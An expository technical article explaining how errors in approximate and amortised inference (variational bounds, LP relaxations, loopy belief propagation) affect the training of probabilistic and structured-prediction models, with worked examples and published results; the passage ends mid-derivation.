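# Learned approximate inference and what its errors do to the model being trained

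## What inference and learning are, and where an approximation enters

Many statistical and machine-learning models explain observations using unobserved quantities called latent variables. A model of documents may explain the words on a page by hidden topics, and a model of medical records may explain symptoms by a disease that no test has confirmed. Inference means working out the values of the latent variables for a particular observation, and doing this exactly takes too much computation for most sizeable models. Amortised inference instead trains a function, nearly always a neural network, to map an observation directly to an approximate answer. Training the original model usually relies on these answers, so errors in them can carry over into that model.

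### A coin tossed twice

*Convergence Theorems for Generalized Alternating Minimization Procedures* (Gunawardana and Byrne, 2005) gives an example that can be worked by hand. Someone tosses a coin twice and reports only whether the two tosses matched. The coin lands heads with probability θ, the model's only parameter. The observation x is the report, which in this case is a match. The latent variable z is the pair of outcomes, which must then be either two heads or two tails. The generative model consists of the rule for drawing z and the rule that turns z into a report. Under this model, two heads have probability θ² and two tails have probability (1 − θ)², so a match has probability θ² + (1 − θ)². This probability, as a function of θ, is the likelihood.

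Inference holds θ fixed and asks which pair came up. At θ = 0.3, two heads have probability 0.09 and two tails 0.49. These add up to 0.58, so given a match the chance of two heads is 0.09/0.58, or about 0.155. The probabilities 0.155 and 0.845 form the posterior. Learning asks instead which θ makes the report most probable. Here the answer is 0 or 1, since a coin that always lands the same way always matches itself, and the worst value is 0.5. (A single observation often pushes an estimate to an extreme like this. With more reports, some of them mismatches, the best θ moves inward.)

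Both jobs pass through the same sum. Bayes' rule gives the posterior as

p(z | x) = p(x, z) / p(x), where p(x) is the sum of p(x, z) over every value of z.

Inference computes the posterior p(z|x) = p(x, z)/p(x), and learning maximises p(x). Kingma and Welling (2019) note in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* that p(x, z) is usually efficient to compute, so a tractable p(x) gives a tractable posterior, and vice versa. In models built from neural networks, p(x) and the posterior are both intractable.

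The sum in the coin example has two terms, but it can have vastly more. Bengio (2013), in *Deep Learning of Representations*, considers a scene seen through haze with ten people in it, each with five uncertain yes-or-no attributes and about a hundred candidate identities, which gives (2⁵ × 100)¹⁰ combinations. The uncertainties are correlated, because friends stand near each other and people dress for the same occasion. Even if only one combination in a hundred is compatible with these correlations, about 10³³ remain. With continuous latent variables, the sum becomes an integral. The obvious way to approximate it is to draw values of z from the prior, the model's distribution over z before any data arrive, and average the probability of the observation given each value. Chen (2025), in *A Frequentist Statistical Introduction to Variational Inference, Autoencoders, and Diffusion Models*, explains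 that this is impractical in high dimensions because the draws hardly ever land where the observation is at all probable.

### Keeping the model apart from the algorithms

The traditional approach keeps the model, the inference algorithm and the learning algorithm separate. The inference algorithm computes posteriors for the model, and the learning algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, calling the inference algorithm whenever it needs a posterior. Part of the appeal is modularity. One can change the inference algorithm without changing the model, for example, by searching for the single most probable z, drawing samples from the posterior with a long random walk, or fitting a simple distribution to it. One can also test the inference algorithm on a model small enough to enumerate, as with the coin, and attribute any failure there to the algorithm. Finally, one can reuse the model. A model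 of diseases and symptoms, fitted once, gives the probable disease from the symptoms or the expected symptoms from the disease.

In a variational autoencoder, the best-known model with an inference network, the generative half is called the decoder and the inference network is called the encoder. Chen stresses that the decoder and the prior already fix the joint distribution. By Bayes' rule, they also fix the true posterior. The encoder is a computational tool for approximating that posterior. If two algorithms return different posteriors for the same model, at least one of them is wrong, and the true posterior determines which.

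The expectation-maximisation algorithm (EM) is the clearest example of this arrangement. Dempster, Laird and Rubin (1977) introduced it to find the parameters that maximise the probability of incomplete data. As Teh's lecture slides, *Probabilistic and Bayesian Machine Learning*, describe it, the E-step fills in the latent variables according to their posterior, and the M-step maximises the likelihood as if those variables had been observed. Both steps use the model, but only the M-step changes it, and it takes the posterior as given, however that posterior was produced.

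In the coin example, starting from θ = 0.3, the E-step gives two heads a posterior probability of 0.155. The M-step then sets θ to the value that best fits two heads with weight 0.155 and two tails with weight 0.845, which is 0.155. This raises the likelihood from 0.58 to 0.74. Another round gives θ = 0.033 and a likelihood of 0.94. With further rounds, θ approaches 0 and the likelihood approaches 1.

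### The variational bound

When the E-step is too expensive, something has to stand in for the posterior, and one identity governs what happens then. Take any distribution q(z) over the latent variables, however poor. Since log p(x) does not involve z, averaging it over values of z drawn from q changes nothing. Bayes' rule allows p(x, z)/p(z | x) to replace p(x) inside the logarithm. Multiplying and dividing by q(z) then splits the average into two:

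log p(x) = E_q[ log p(x, z) − log q(z) ] + E_q[ log q(z) − log p(z | x) ]

E_q stands for the average over z drawn from q. The right-hand average is the KL divergence from q to the true posterior, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are equal. The left-hand average is the variational bound, which much of the literature calls the evidence lower bound or ELBO. In words:

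log-likelihood = variational bound + KL(approximate posterior ‖ true posterior)

The bound is useful as a training target because it never exceeds the log-likelihood and contains only p(x, z) and q, both of which take little compute to evaluate.

The E-step of EM holds θ fixed and sets q to the exact posterior, so the KL term vanishes and the bound equals the log-likelihood. The M-step then holds q fixed and changes θ to raise the bound. The log-likelihood at the new θ is at least as high as the raised bound, so it cannot have fallen.

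Neal and Hinton (1998) noticed in *A View of the EM Algorithm* that this argument does not require a full E-step. Both steps increase the same function, the variational bound, which Neal and Hinton compare to the negative free energy of physics. Any change to q that raises the bound is therefore progress, even if q does not yet match the posterior. With a large dataset, one can update the posterior for a single unobserved variable, run an M-step immediately, and update the others later. This incremental version converged faster than ordinary EM in their experiment on fitting a mixture model.

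The guarantee covers the bound, though, and the likelihood itself may fall along the way. Gunawardana and Byrne proved that, under mild conditions, incremental EM still converges to a stationary point of the likelihood, where its slope is zero, as at a maximum. This works because q can eventually match the exact posterior, as later steps complete what each partial step leaves unfinished. Most practical approximations choose q from a family that does not contain the posterior, so this argument does not apply to them.

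Bengio writes that the traditional separation has "clear advantages but may be suboptimal". Bengio argues that an inference procedure learned jointly with a particular model can specialise to it, and so be faster and more accurate than a generic one. Bengio also warns that approximate inference can do harm during training as well as at test time, because it is often part of the inner loop of learning. The paper proposes a system that skips explicit latent variables and is trained directly on its final output.

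### Two parts of the gap

The KL term in the identity is the inference gap, which is the log-likelihood minus the variational bound. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018) split this gap by source in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*.

Older variational methods choose a family of simple distributions, say Gaussians with independent coordinates, and search that family afresh for every observation. Call the best member for a given observation q*. Unless the true posterior happens to lie in the family, even q* falls short, and the KL divergence from q* to the posterior is the approximation gap. Amortised inference drops the separate searches. A single network, with one set of parameters φ, takes any observation and returns a member of the family, which may not be q*. The further loss is the amortisation gap:

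inference gap = [ log p(x) − bound at q* ] + [ bound at q* − bound at q ]

The coin example can show both the approximation gap and the amortisation gap. Suppose the family only allows the probability of two heads to be between 0.4 and 0.6, while the true posterior at θ = 0.3 is 0.155. The best permitted answer is 0.4, which leaves an approximation gap of 0.17 nats (units of log-likelihood with natural logarithms). Now suppose that a network, which must use the same parameters for other observations, returns 0.5 here. The inference gap grows to 0.32 nats, and the extra 0.15 is the amortisation gap.

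The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A richer family reduces the approximation gap; a larger network, or more training, or a few steps of search starting from the network's answer, reduces the amortisation gap. Some amortisation gaps resist a larger network altogether. Margossian and Blei (2023), in *Amortized Variational Inference*, worked out when a shared function can match the separate searches exactly. It can in simple hierarchical models, a broad class that takes in many of the models in machine learning. In other models a function that sees more than one observation at a time may do better, but there are cases, hidden Markov models among them, in which the gap cannot be closed. (A hidden Markov model describes a sequence whose latent state at each moment depends on the state before.)

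### Two ways to train an inference network

One way is to train the network on the variational bound. With the generative model fixed, log p(x) does not depend on φ, so by the identity any increase in the bound lowers KL(q ‖ p(z | x)), the divergence from the approximate posterior to the true one, by the same amount. This direction is called the reverse KL. The variational autoencoder is trained this way, with θ and φ adjusted together to raise the bound. Because φ controls the distribution from which z is sampled, a sample of z has no obvious derivative with respect to φ. For continuous latent variables, Kingma and Welling solve this by writing z as a smooth function of the network's output and independent noise, for instance mean plus standard deviation times noise. This method does not apply directly to discrete latent variables.

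The other way needs no real observations at all. Draw z from the prior, run the generative model forwards to get an x that goes with it, and repeat. Then train the network to assign high probability to the z that really produced each x. This is ordinary supervised learning, with labels that are correct by construction, and it works for discrete latent variables as readily as for continuous ones. *Amortized Inference of Multi-Modal Posteriors using Likelihood-Weighted Normalizing Flows* (2025) has the short argument for what it minimises. The KL divergence from a reference distribution to q is the average of the reference's own log-probability minus the average of log q. Only the log q part depends on φ, so maximising log q on samples is the same as minimising the divergence. For an inference network the reference is the true posterior, and averaging over x gives

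average of −log q(z | x) over simulated pairs = average of KL(p(z | x) ‖ q(z | x)) + a constant

This is the forward KL divergence, with the true posterior as its first argument. *Globally Convergent Variational Inference* (2025) notes that the same objective has several names, including the sleep phase of a wake-sleep algorithm and, with some differences, neural posterior estimation.

The order matters a lot in practice when the family is too simple. For example, the posterior might have two equal narrow peaks, at −3 and +3, each with standard deviation 0.5, while the network can return only a single Gaussian. The reverse KL heavily penalises q for putting weight where the posterior has none, so the best q sits on one peak and ignores the other, leaving a divergence of log 2, about 0.7 nats. The forward KL heavily penalises q for missing places where the posterior does have weight, so the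 best q matches the overall mean and spread. This gives a wide Gaussian centred on 0, where the posterior has almost no weight. *Globally Convergent Variational Inference* describes forward-KL solutions as generally overdispersed and considers this an advantage over reverse-KL ones, which it often is for someone who wants to know how uncertain to be.

In the two-peak example, the wide Gaussian may not be the better approximation for training the generative model on the bound. The gap between the log-likelihood and the bound is the reverse KL, whatever objective trained the inference network. That gap is nearly 6 nats for the wide Gaussian and 0.7 nats for the one that covers a single peak.

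The two objectives also average over different data. Training on the bound uses real observations, while training on simulated pairs uses observations generated by the current model. Early in learning, when the model is poor, its simulated observations may look nothing like the real ones, and the network is then trained on the wrong inputs. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) adds that wake-sleep, which trains the inference network on the forward KL and the generative model on the reverse KL, is not guaranteed to reach a maximum of the likelihood.

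### How the error reaches the model

The exact gradient of log p(x) with respect to θ is the average of the gradient of log p(x, z) over z drawn from the true posterior. Training on the bound takes the same average over z drawn from q. At this point the approximation enters learning, because the update treats the network's guesses about z as if they were posterior samples. Differentiating the identity shows what the substitution costs:

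gradient of the bound = gradient of the log-likelihood − gradient of the KL term

This equation depends on the gradient of the KL term, not its size. A gap of 50 nats that is constant in θ has zero gradient and does no harm to learning, but a gap of half a nat that changes quickly with θ can push the parameters the wrong way.

Gunawardana and Byrne's coin shows this happening. The approximate posterior for two heads is again restricted to the range 0.4 to 0.6, and θ starts at 0.3. The exact posterior is 0.155, so the restricted E-step returns 0.4, the closest value allowed. The M-step then sets θ to 0.4. The next E-step returns 0.4 again, so learning stops after one round. The likelihood has dropped from 0.58 to 0.52, and the log-likelihood from −0.545 to −0.654. The bound, which is the procedure's only measure of progress, rose from −0.718 to −0.673 because the gap between it and the log-likelihood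 shrank from 0.173 to 0.019, which is more than the log-likelihood fell.

They also prove, more generally, that variational EM, which is EM with the E-step restricted to a tractable family, can settle at a stationary point of the likelihood only if the slope of the KL term is also zero there. That could happen by coincidence. It would also happen if the KL term did not depend on θ, but the independence assumptions that make inference tractable rule this out, because the KL term is always smaller for a model that satisfies those assumptions than for one that does not. Their example is the Boltzmann machine, a network of on-off units with adjustable connections, under an approximation that treats the hidden units as independent given the data. Learning can stop at a stationary point of the likelihood only if the connections between hidden units are zero, that is, if the model lacks the structure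 that the approximation could not represent.

This drift is usually called co-adaptation. During training, the model changes so that its own posterior suits the approximation. The theorem establishes that, apart from degenerate cases, training stops away from the maximum, but not how far away. The distance could be trivial or ruinous, and only measurement on particular models can determine it.

An invented example puts the same thing as a choice between two finished models. The figures are average nats per observation.

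| | Log-likelihood | Inference gap | Variational bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −90 | 5 | −95 |
| Model B | −92 | 1 | −93 |

Training on the bound picks B, whose bound is 2 nats higher, even though B's log-likelihood is 2 nats lower, which makes a typical observation about seven times less probable under B than under A. If both models had a gap of 5, the bounds would be −95 and −97 and training would pick A, as it would if both had a gap of 50. Training picks the worse model here because the gaps differ by 4 nats and the log-likelihoods by only 2. With an inference network that brought A's gap below 3, training would pick A.

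Someone who will always query the model through this same inference network might still prefer B, because the network describes B's latent variables well and A's poorly, and they may care about that more than about the likelihood. But this should be a deliberate choice, and the bounds alone don't show that there is one to make, since either model could have the higher log-likelihood given bounds of −95 and −93. Finding out which does requires a separate estimate of the log-likelihood. The estimate that Cremer and colleagues describe as a common yardstick draws many values of z from the inference network, weights each by p(x, z)/q(z | x), and averages the weights before taking the logarithm. As the number of draws grows, the result approaches the true log-likelihood.

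## Two small graphical models on which learning fails

The best-known warning about approximate inference in training comes from *Structured Learning with Approximate Inference* (Kulesza and Pereira, 2007), which presents two tiny models on which learning goes wrong. The inference methods in both are hand-designed and involve no neural network, but the paper is still the standard source for concerns about learned inference. Bengio cites it when warning that approximate inference compounded with function approximation "could be very hurtful", and *Reified Context Models* (2015) credits it as the first study of how approximate inference and learning interact.

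The setting is structured prediction, where an output has many parts that depend on one another, such as the parse of a sentence or the labels of all the pixels in an image. The model is a graph whose nodes are the parts and whose edges join parts that influence each other directly. Nodes and edges all contribute to a score for each possible labelling of the graph, and inference means finding the labelling with the highest score. The labels are latent variables at prediction time, but the training examples include the correct labels, so learning is easier here than with the coin, where nobody ever sees the two tosses. The learner runs inference, compares the result with the correct labelling, and changes the weights if the two differ, so an inference error can affect learning only through that comparison.

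### A triangle that no weights can fit

Kulesza and Pereira's smaller model has three nodes, each joined to the other two. Node 1 may take label A or B, node 2 may take B or C, and node 3 may take C or A, so any two nodes have exactly one label in common. An edge adds its strength λ to the score only when its two nodes have the same label. If nodes 1 and 2 both take B, node 3 cannot match either, so at most one edge can add to the score. The best labelling gives the same label to the two nodes joined by the strongest edge.

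To find this labelling by computer, one can write the search as an integer program. Each possible label of each node gets an indicator that is 0 or 1, and so does each possible agreement. A node's indicators add up to at most 1, and the indicator for an agreement cannot exceed the indicators for the labels it depends on. Integer programs are hard to solve in general. The linear-programming relaxation drops the requirement of whole numbers and lets each indicator take any value from 0 to 1, which makes the problem easy. It also admits solutions that are not labellings at all. In the triangle, one can give every node half of each of its labels. Every edge then agrees by half, and the score is

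(λ₁₂ + λ₂₃ + λ₃₁) / 2

This is at most 3/2 times the largest λ, so the relaxation never overstates the best score by more than half, which is fairly good for a guarantee of this kind. But whenever half the sum of the λs exceeds the largest λ, the relaxation returns the half-and-half solution, which contains no information about which edge should agree.

In the learning problem, each input consists of three positive numbers, one per edge, and an edge's strength is its number times a positive weight, λ = wx. The inputs (4, 3, 3), (3, 4, 3) and (3, 3, 4) are equally likely, and in the correct labelling the two ends of the edge with the largest number agree. This is trivial to learn with exact inference. With weights of (1, 1, 1), the strengths equal the inputs, so the strongest edge is always the right one, and small changes to the weights do no harm.

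With the relaxation, the same weights fail on the input (4, 3, 3), because half the sum is 5 and the largest strength is 4. Other weights do not help. For the right edge to be the strongest on all three inputs, 4 times any weight must exceed 3 times any other, so w₂₃ and w₃₁ must both be larger than ¾w₁₂. On the input (4, 3, 3), half the sum of the strengths is then

½(4w₁₂ + 3w₂₃ + 3w₃₁) > ½(4 + 9/4 + 9/4)w₁₂ = 4.25w₁₂

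while the right labelling scores only 4w₁₂. The relaxation returns the half-and-half solution again, and by symmetry it does so on the other two inputs.

A variant of this argument shows how much accuracy is lost. The relaxation is right on (4, 3, 3) only if 4w₁₂ is at least 3w₂₃ + 3w₃₁. Adding this to the matching conditions for the other two inputs would require 4 times the total weight to be at least 6 times that total, which is impossible. So with any weights, the relaxation gets at least one of the three inputs wrong. With weights (1, 1, 0.1) it gets only the third wrong, so its lowest possible error rate is one in three, whereas exact inference makes no errors. More data or a better optimiser would not lower that rate.

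### A perceptron that moves away from the answer

The other example uses loopy belief propagation. In belief propagation, each node repeatedly passes its neighbours a message that sums up how strongly the rest of the graph supports each label. The result is exact on a graph without cycles but only approximate on a graph with them, because evidence can travel round a loop and be counted again at the same node.

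The graph has four nodes, two of type A and two of type B, and an edge joins every pair except the two A nodes. Each node takes the label −1 or +1. An A node adds α to the score if its label is +1, and a B node adds β. Each edge adds so much to the score when its two nodes have the same label that the best labelling is always all −1 or all +1, so exact inference gives every node the sign of α + β.

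The messages can be followed by hand. Let a be the logarithm of the message for label +1 from an A node to a B node, b the one from B to A, and c the one between the two Bs. All start at zero, and each round replaces them with

a = α + b, b = β + a + c, c = β + 2a

where the right-hand sides use the values from the round before. The messages grow without limit as combinations of α and β, and the coefficient of β settles at about 1.0893 times that of α. (The ratio is 1/r + 1/r², where r ≈ 1.521 solves r³ = r + 2.) Belief propagation therefore returns the sign of α + 1.0893β. The B nodes, which have an edge between them, count for about 9% too much.

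This matters only if α and β have opposite signs and α is larger in magnitude by less than 9%. With α = 1 and β = −0.95, the exact sum is 0.05 and the best labelling is all +1. Belief propagation computes 1 − 1.035 = −0.035 and returns all −1.

Kulesza and Pereira turn this into a learning problem with two weights and two training examples. In example (a), α = w₁ and β = 0.95w₂, and the right labelling is all −1. In example (b), α = w₂ and β = 0.95w₁, and the right labelling is all +1. The two inference methods put opposite demands on the weights:

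| | Example (a) | Example (b) | Weights that satisfy both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inference | w₁ + 0.95w₂ < 0 | 0.95w₁ + w₂ > 0 | (−1, 1) |
| Belief propagation | w₁ + 1.035w₂ < 0 | 1.035w₁ + w₂ > 0 | (1, −1) |

The learning rule is the perceptron, which changes the weights only after a mistake, adding the features of the right labelling and subtracting those of the predicted one. A mistake on (a) subtracts (1, 0.95) from the weights, and a mistake on (b) adds (0.95, 1). Starting from zero and counting a tie as +1, the first two passes through the data go like this:

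| Pass and example | Weights before | Belief propagation's sum | Predicted | Right | Weights after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a) | (0, 0) | 0 | +1 | −1 | (−1, −0.95) |
| 1 (b) | (−1, −0.95) | −1.985 | −1 | +1 | (−0.05, 0.05) |
| 2 (a) | (−0.05, 0.05) | 0.002 | +1 | −1 | (−1.05, −0.90) |
| 2 (b) | (−1.05, −0.90) | −1.987 | −1 | +1 | (−0.10, 0.10) |

Each pass adds a net (−0.05, +0.05) to the weights. After n passes the weights are (−0.05n, 0.05n), the opposite direction from the weights (1, −1) that would work. Belief propagation's sum for (a) is then 0.05n × 0.035, which should be negative but is always positive and grows with n, so the mistakes never stop.

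With exact inference the same rule would have finished after one pass, because (−0.05, 0.05) already labels both examples correctly. The perceptron has found good weights for the model as written, but belief propagation gets every answer wrong with them. Switching to exact inference after training would make every answer right.

### Separability and algorithmic separability

Kulesza and Pereira call a dataset separable if some choice of weights gives zero loss under exact inference, and algorithmically separable if some choice gives zero loss when a particular inference algorithm makes the predictions. The triangle data are separable but not algorithmically separable under the relaxation, so no learning rule can find weights that give zero loss with it. The four-node data are separable in both senses, but the weights that give zero loss under exact inference are opposite to those that do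 so under approximate inference. The perceptron moves the weights in the wrong direction because its update assumes that the predicted labelling has the highest score.

The triangle therefore needs a different inference method or a different model, while the four-node data need only a different learning rule. Kulesza and Pereira note that a grid search over the weights would succeed, though slowly. A rule that differentiates the final error through belief propagation would be more efficient.

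### What can be guaranteed for the relaxation

Unlike belief propagation, the relaxation performs exact inference over a larger set, which contains all the original solutions plus fractional ones. Proofs for exact inference therefore still apply, with the fractional solutions counted as wrong answers.

Kulesza and Pereira use this to adapt a known bound for the perceptron. Suppose that some weight vector w* of length 1 scores the right labelling at least m above every other solution, including fractional ones, on every example. Suppose also that the features of the right labelling and of any other solution differ by a vector of length at most R. Then the perceptron with relaxed inference makes at most R²/m² mistakes, however long the sequence of examples. If R is 10 and m is 0.5, the bound is 400 mistakes.

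The proof bounds the length of the weight vector w from below and above. Let d be the vector that a mistake adds to w, the features of the right labelling minus those of the prediction. Each mistake raises w · w* by at least m, so after k mistakes w has length at least km. Each mistake also changes the squared length of w by 2w · d + |d|². The term w · d cannot be positive, because the prediction had the highest score in a set that contains the right labelling. The squared length is therefore at most kR² after k mistakes, and combining the two bounds gives k ≤ R²/m².

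The step about w · d fails under belief propagation. In the second pass above, at weights (−0.05, 0.05), all −1 scores higher than all +1 on example (a), but belief propagation returns all +1. The perceptron then updates weights that already ranked the two labellings correctly. *Structured Perceptron with Inexact Search* (Huang, Fayong and Guo, 2012) presents a family of perceptrons that update only when the wrong labelling outscores the right one, and proves that they converge under its own separability conditions. On the four-node data, such a rule would stop updating after the first pass, but belief propagation would still mislabel both examples. Avoiding bad updates is therefore not enough to produce weights that suit the inference method.

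The mistake bound assumes that some weights fit the data perfectly under the relaxation. Kulesza and Pereira's other positive result drops this assumption. It is a PAC-Bayes bound, which limits the expected loss of a randomised predictor on new data in terms of its performance on a training sample. The training sample has n independent draws from a fixed distribution. The loss lies between 0 and 1, and fractional solutions must have a loss too. At prediction time the weights are a random draw from a Gaussian centred on the trained weights w, although a version with fixed weights also exists. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every w at once,

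expected loss ≤ empirical risk + √[ (B²|w|² ln(2Ln / B²|w|²) + ln(n/δ)) / (2(n − 1)) ] + B²|w|²/n

where L is the number of indicators in the program and B limits the length of the feature vector for a single node or edge. The empirical risk is deliberately pessimistic. For each training input it takes the largest loss among all the solutions that the model could easily confuse with its prediction, meaning those whose score is close to the prediction's relative to their distance from it.

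The last two terms shrink as n grows, so with enough data, training performance is a reliable guide to performance on new data. But the bound concerns performance under the relaxation and doesn't compare it with exact inference. The triangle data can satisfy every assumption, yet the bound doesn't guarantee good performance there, because no weights give a low empirical risk.

Martins, Smith and Xing (2009), in *Polyhedral Outer Approximations with Application to Natural Language Parsing*, supply part of the missing comparison. They bound how far the training loss under the relaxation can exceed the exact loss. The bound grows with the size of the weights and with the distance from the fractional solutions to the nearest valid labelling. They also show that the data are algorithmically separable if exact inference separates them with a large margin, using weights that are small enough relative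 to a similar distance. The triangle's weights cannot meet that condition.

A guarantee on the accuracy of inference can sometimes carry over to learning when the scoring functions have enough structure. *Learning Mixtures of Submodular Shells with Application to Document Summarization* (2012) starts from Kulesza and Pereira's warning. It restricts the model to submodular scores, in which the gain from adding a given sentence never rises as the summary grows, and uses their approximation guarantees to bound the extra loss from approximate learning.

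### How contrived are the examples?

Both failures depend on the particular numbers in the examples. If the 0.95 in the four-node data were 0.90, belief propagation would compute 0.98 instead of 1.035, its constraints on the weights would point the same way as those from exact inference, and the perceptron would finish after one pass. If the triangle's inputs had a 7 in place of each 4, half the sum at weights (1, 1, 1) would be 6.5 and the relaxation would label everything correctly. Kulesza and Pereira also point out that both examples have strong edges. In the triangle, the nodes carry no evidence of their own.

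So the counterexamples establish that an accuracy guarantee for inference does not guarantee learning. They say nothing about how often learning fails.

Later theory suggests that models other than the triangle can also lack good parameters. In *What Cannot be Learned with Bethe Approximations*, Heinemann and Globerson (2012) studied maximum-likelihood learning with the Bethe approximation, the objective whose stationary points belief propagation finds. With exact inference, the fitted model reproduces the data's marginals, which are the frequencies of each variable's values and of each neighbouring pair's joint values. They proved that for some marginals no parameters achieve this under the Bethe approximation, so even a perfect optimiser would fail.

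For on-off variables that all behave alike, Heinemann and Globerson derive a condition under which the Bethe approximation cannot match the marginals. It depends only on the numbers of nodes and edges. On a 3 × 3 grid whose edges wrap around, which has 9 nodes and 18 edges, with each variable on half the time, the condition holds when neighbours are on together more than a third of the time. That is a fairly ordinary amount of correlation, since independent variables would be on together a quarter of the time. There are no such cases on trees and single loops, while on very dense graphs almost any positive correlation between neighbours is enough. They do not rule out learning with the Bethe approximation, since it may work well on the marginals that it can match.

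### Tests on real tasks

Finley and Joachims (2008), in *Training Structural SVMs when Exact Inference is Intractable*, compared inference methods used during training on four real datasets and two synthetic ones. The task was to decide which of 6 to 14 labels apply to an item, using a model with an edge between every pair of labels. With so few labels, a computer can check every combination, so they could also train with exact inference.

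Their learner, the structural support vector machine, requires the right labelling to outscore each wrong one by a margin that increases with how wrong it is. Training searches for the requirement that the current weights violate most, adds it to a list, refits the weights to the list, and stops when the search finds no further violation. This search is an inference problem. The table gives the percentage of test labels that were wrong when the same inference method was used for training and prediction, along with results for a model without edges and for assigning the same fixed labelling to every item.

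| Dataset | Exact | Relaxation | Belief propagation | No edges | Fixed labelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 10.06 | 10.49 | 10.54 | 11.43 | 18.10 |
| Yeast | 20.23 | 20.49 | 24.32 | 20.91 | 25.09 |
| Reuters | 5.59 | 6.38 | 15.80 | 4.96 | 15.80 |
| Mediamill | 18.75 | 18.29 | 22.83 | 18.60 | 25.37 |
| Synthetic 1 | 6.86 | 8.94 | 13.94 | 8.99 | 16.34 |
| Synthetic 2 | 7.04 | 6.29 | 10.00 | 9.80 | 10.00 |

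Training with the relaxation did about as well as exact training, significantly worse on two datasets and significantly better on two. Training with belief propagation did much worse on five of the six datasets. On Reuters and the second synthetic set, the resulting model did no better than the fixed labelling. The Reuters figure was still 15.80 with exact inference at prediction time, so the problem was in the learned weights.

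The mechanism differs slightly from the perceptron's. Belief propagation sometimes settles on a very poor labelling, so the search finds no violated requirement even though one exists. Training then stops early, with the weights barely fitted. The relaxation cannot make this error, because it searches a larger set that includes every labelling. Finley and Joachims call methods like the relaxation overgenerating, and methods that search only some of the labellings, such as belief propagation and greedy search, undergenerating. They prove that overgenerating methods keep most of the theoretical guarantees of exact training, though the extra requirements may make the solution suboptimal.

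They had also compared the methods on prediction alone, using 1,000 random problems. The relaxation did very badly because it left so many labels undecided, while belief propagation often found the best labelling. Kulesza and Pereira's point therefore held in a realistic setting, where how well a method predicted was a poor guide to how well it worked for training.

In another experiment, Finley and Joachims replaced the exact search with one that returned a labelling with a known fraction of the best score. At a fraction of 0.9, test loss on the four real datasets stayed within one percentage point of the loss from exact training, but on the first synthetic set it nearly doubled, from 6.86 to 13.19. At 0.5, the loss on Mediamill was 30.42, worse than that of the fixed labelling. Moderate inference errors usually did little harm, but the exceptions could not be predicted from the size of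 the error.

The edges in these datasets often mattered little. On Reuters the model without edges beat both exact and relaxed training, perhaps because Finley and Joachims had kept only the ten most frequent labels, which removed many of the dependencies. When the evidence for each label is strong on its own, an inference method that handles the edges badly can do less damage.

Martins and colleagues found no harm from the relaxation in dependency parsing, which assigns each word in a sentence a parent word. On a model simple enough for exact inference, exact and relaxed training gave accuracies of 89.86% and 89.80% for Danish, 83.15% and 83.55% for Dutch, 90.66% both times for Portuguese, and 84.05% and 83.93% for Slovene. The relaxation also let them train a richer model, for which exact training was too slow. This raised accuracy by 0.8 to 2.4 points, so the benefit of the richer model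 outweighed any error the relaxation introduced.

### Why relaxed training usually works

Training with relaxed inference tends to produce models on which the relaxation makes no error. On the Yeast dataset, Finley and Joachims found that relaxed inference left 84.30% of labels undecided in the model trained with exact inference and 0.43% in the model trained with relaxed inference. The model trained with exact inference had a test loss of 20.23 when tested with exact inference and 45.90 when tested with relaxed inference. The model trained with relaxed inference had a test loss of about 20.5 with either.

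Meshi, Mahdavi and colleagues (2015), in *Train and Test Tightness of LP Relaxations in Structured Prediction*, explain this by splitting the quantity that relaxed training pushes down:

relaxed optimum − right labelling = (relaxed optimum − best valid labelling) + (best valid labelling − right labelling)

Each term is a nonnegative difference in score, and the first bracket is the relaxation's error. Relaxed training reduces the left-hand side, which tends to reduce that error too. Exact training reduces only the last bracket, so it may leave the relaxation's error large or even increase it.

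Finley and Joachims argued instead that the learner avoids undecided labels because they always count as partly wrong during training. Meshi and colleagues tested their own explanation by training on random labels. Accuracy collapsed, as expected, but the relaxation was exact on 100% of the training examples, whereas with random weights it was exact in none of 20 trials. This favours their explanation because it shows that a model can become suited to the relaxation while performing poorly at the task. They also proved that, given enough examples, the share on which the relaxation is exact carries over from training data to test data. Kulesza and Pereira's bounds guaranteed this only for algorithmically separable data, which Meshi and colleagues say is rare in real tasks.

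This is co-adaptation again, as with the coin, but on these tasks it mostly helped. The model moved to a region where the approximation is accurate, and that region happened to contain models about as good as any. This outcome isn't guaranteed. The triangle has no such region, and Meshi and colleagues construct a small dataset on which relaxed training leaves the relaxation inexact, though they think this is unlikely to arise in practice.

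These guarantees depend on the relaxation's larger search set, which is lost when an inference network replaces the relaxation. *Learning Energy-Based Approximate Inference Networks for Structured Applications in NLP* (2021), a thesis on language tasks, trains a network to produce outputs that are badly wrong but have low energy under the model (energy is the score with its sign reversed), so that training can raise their energy. If the network never produces a wrong output that has very low energy, training never corrects it. Belief propagation failed in the same way on Reuters. Fully retraining the network after each change to the model would take too much computation, so the thesis updates the two in turn, and reports that this joint training can be unstable.

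## Training the approximate system as a whole

With the weights (1, −1), belief propagation labelled all of Kulesza and Pereira's four-node data correctly, even though those weights were wrong for the model as written. *Estimating the “Wrong” Graphical Model* (Wainwright, 2006) had already shown more generally that wrong parameters can be an advantage. When prediction has to rely on approximate inference, a model fitted with the same approximation can beat one with the true parameters, because the errors in fitting and predicting partly cancel.

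### Errors that cancel

In an invented example, three on-off variables form a triangle, and each edge multiplies the weight of a labelling by 3 if its two ends agree. Of the eight labellings, the two in which all three variables agree have weight 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. In the other six only one edge agrees, so they each have weight 3. The weights add up to 72, and variables 1 and 2 agree with probability (27 + 27 + 3 + 3)/72 = 5/6.

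Belief propagation gives 3/4 instead. No node has evidence of its own, so every message is uniform, and the result for nodes 1 and 2 depends only on the edge between them. This leaves out the support that arrives through node 3.

Now suppose someone has plenty of data from this model and wants to estimate the edge strength r, whose true value is 3. Maximum likelihood with exact inference returns 3. Fitting with belief propagation means choosing the r at which its answer, r/(r + 1), equals the observed frequency of 5/6, so r = 5. More data will not correct this estimate. But belief propagation gives the right frequency with r = 5, whereas with the true r = 3 it gives 3/4.

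Wainwright's general argument has the same form. The likelihood of such a model contains a normalising constant, the sum of the weights of all labellings (72 in the triangle), and this is the part that takes too much computation. Putting an approximation in its place gives the surrogate likelihood. Maximising that yields parameters θ̂ whose approximate marginals match those of the data. Write µ for exact marginals, τ for approximate ones and θ* for the true parameters. With unlimited data,

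τ(θ̂) = µ(θ*)

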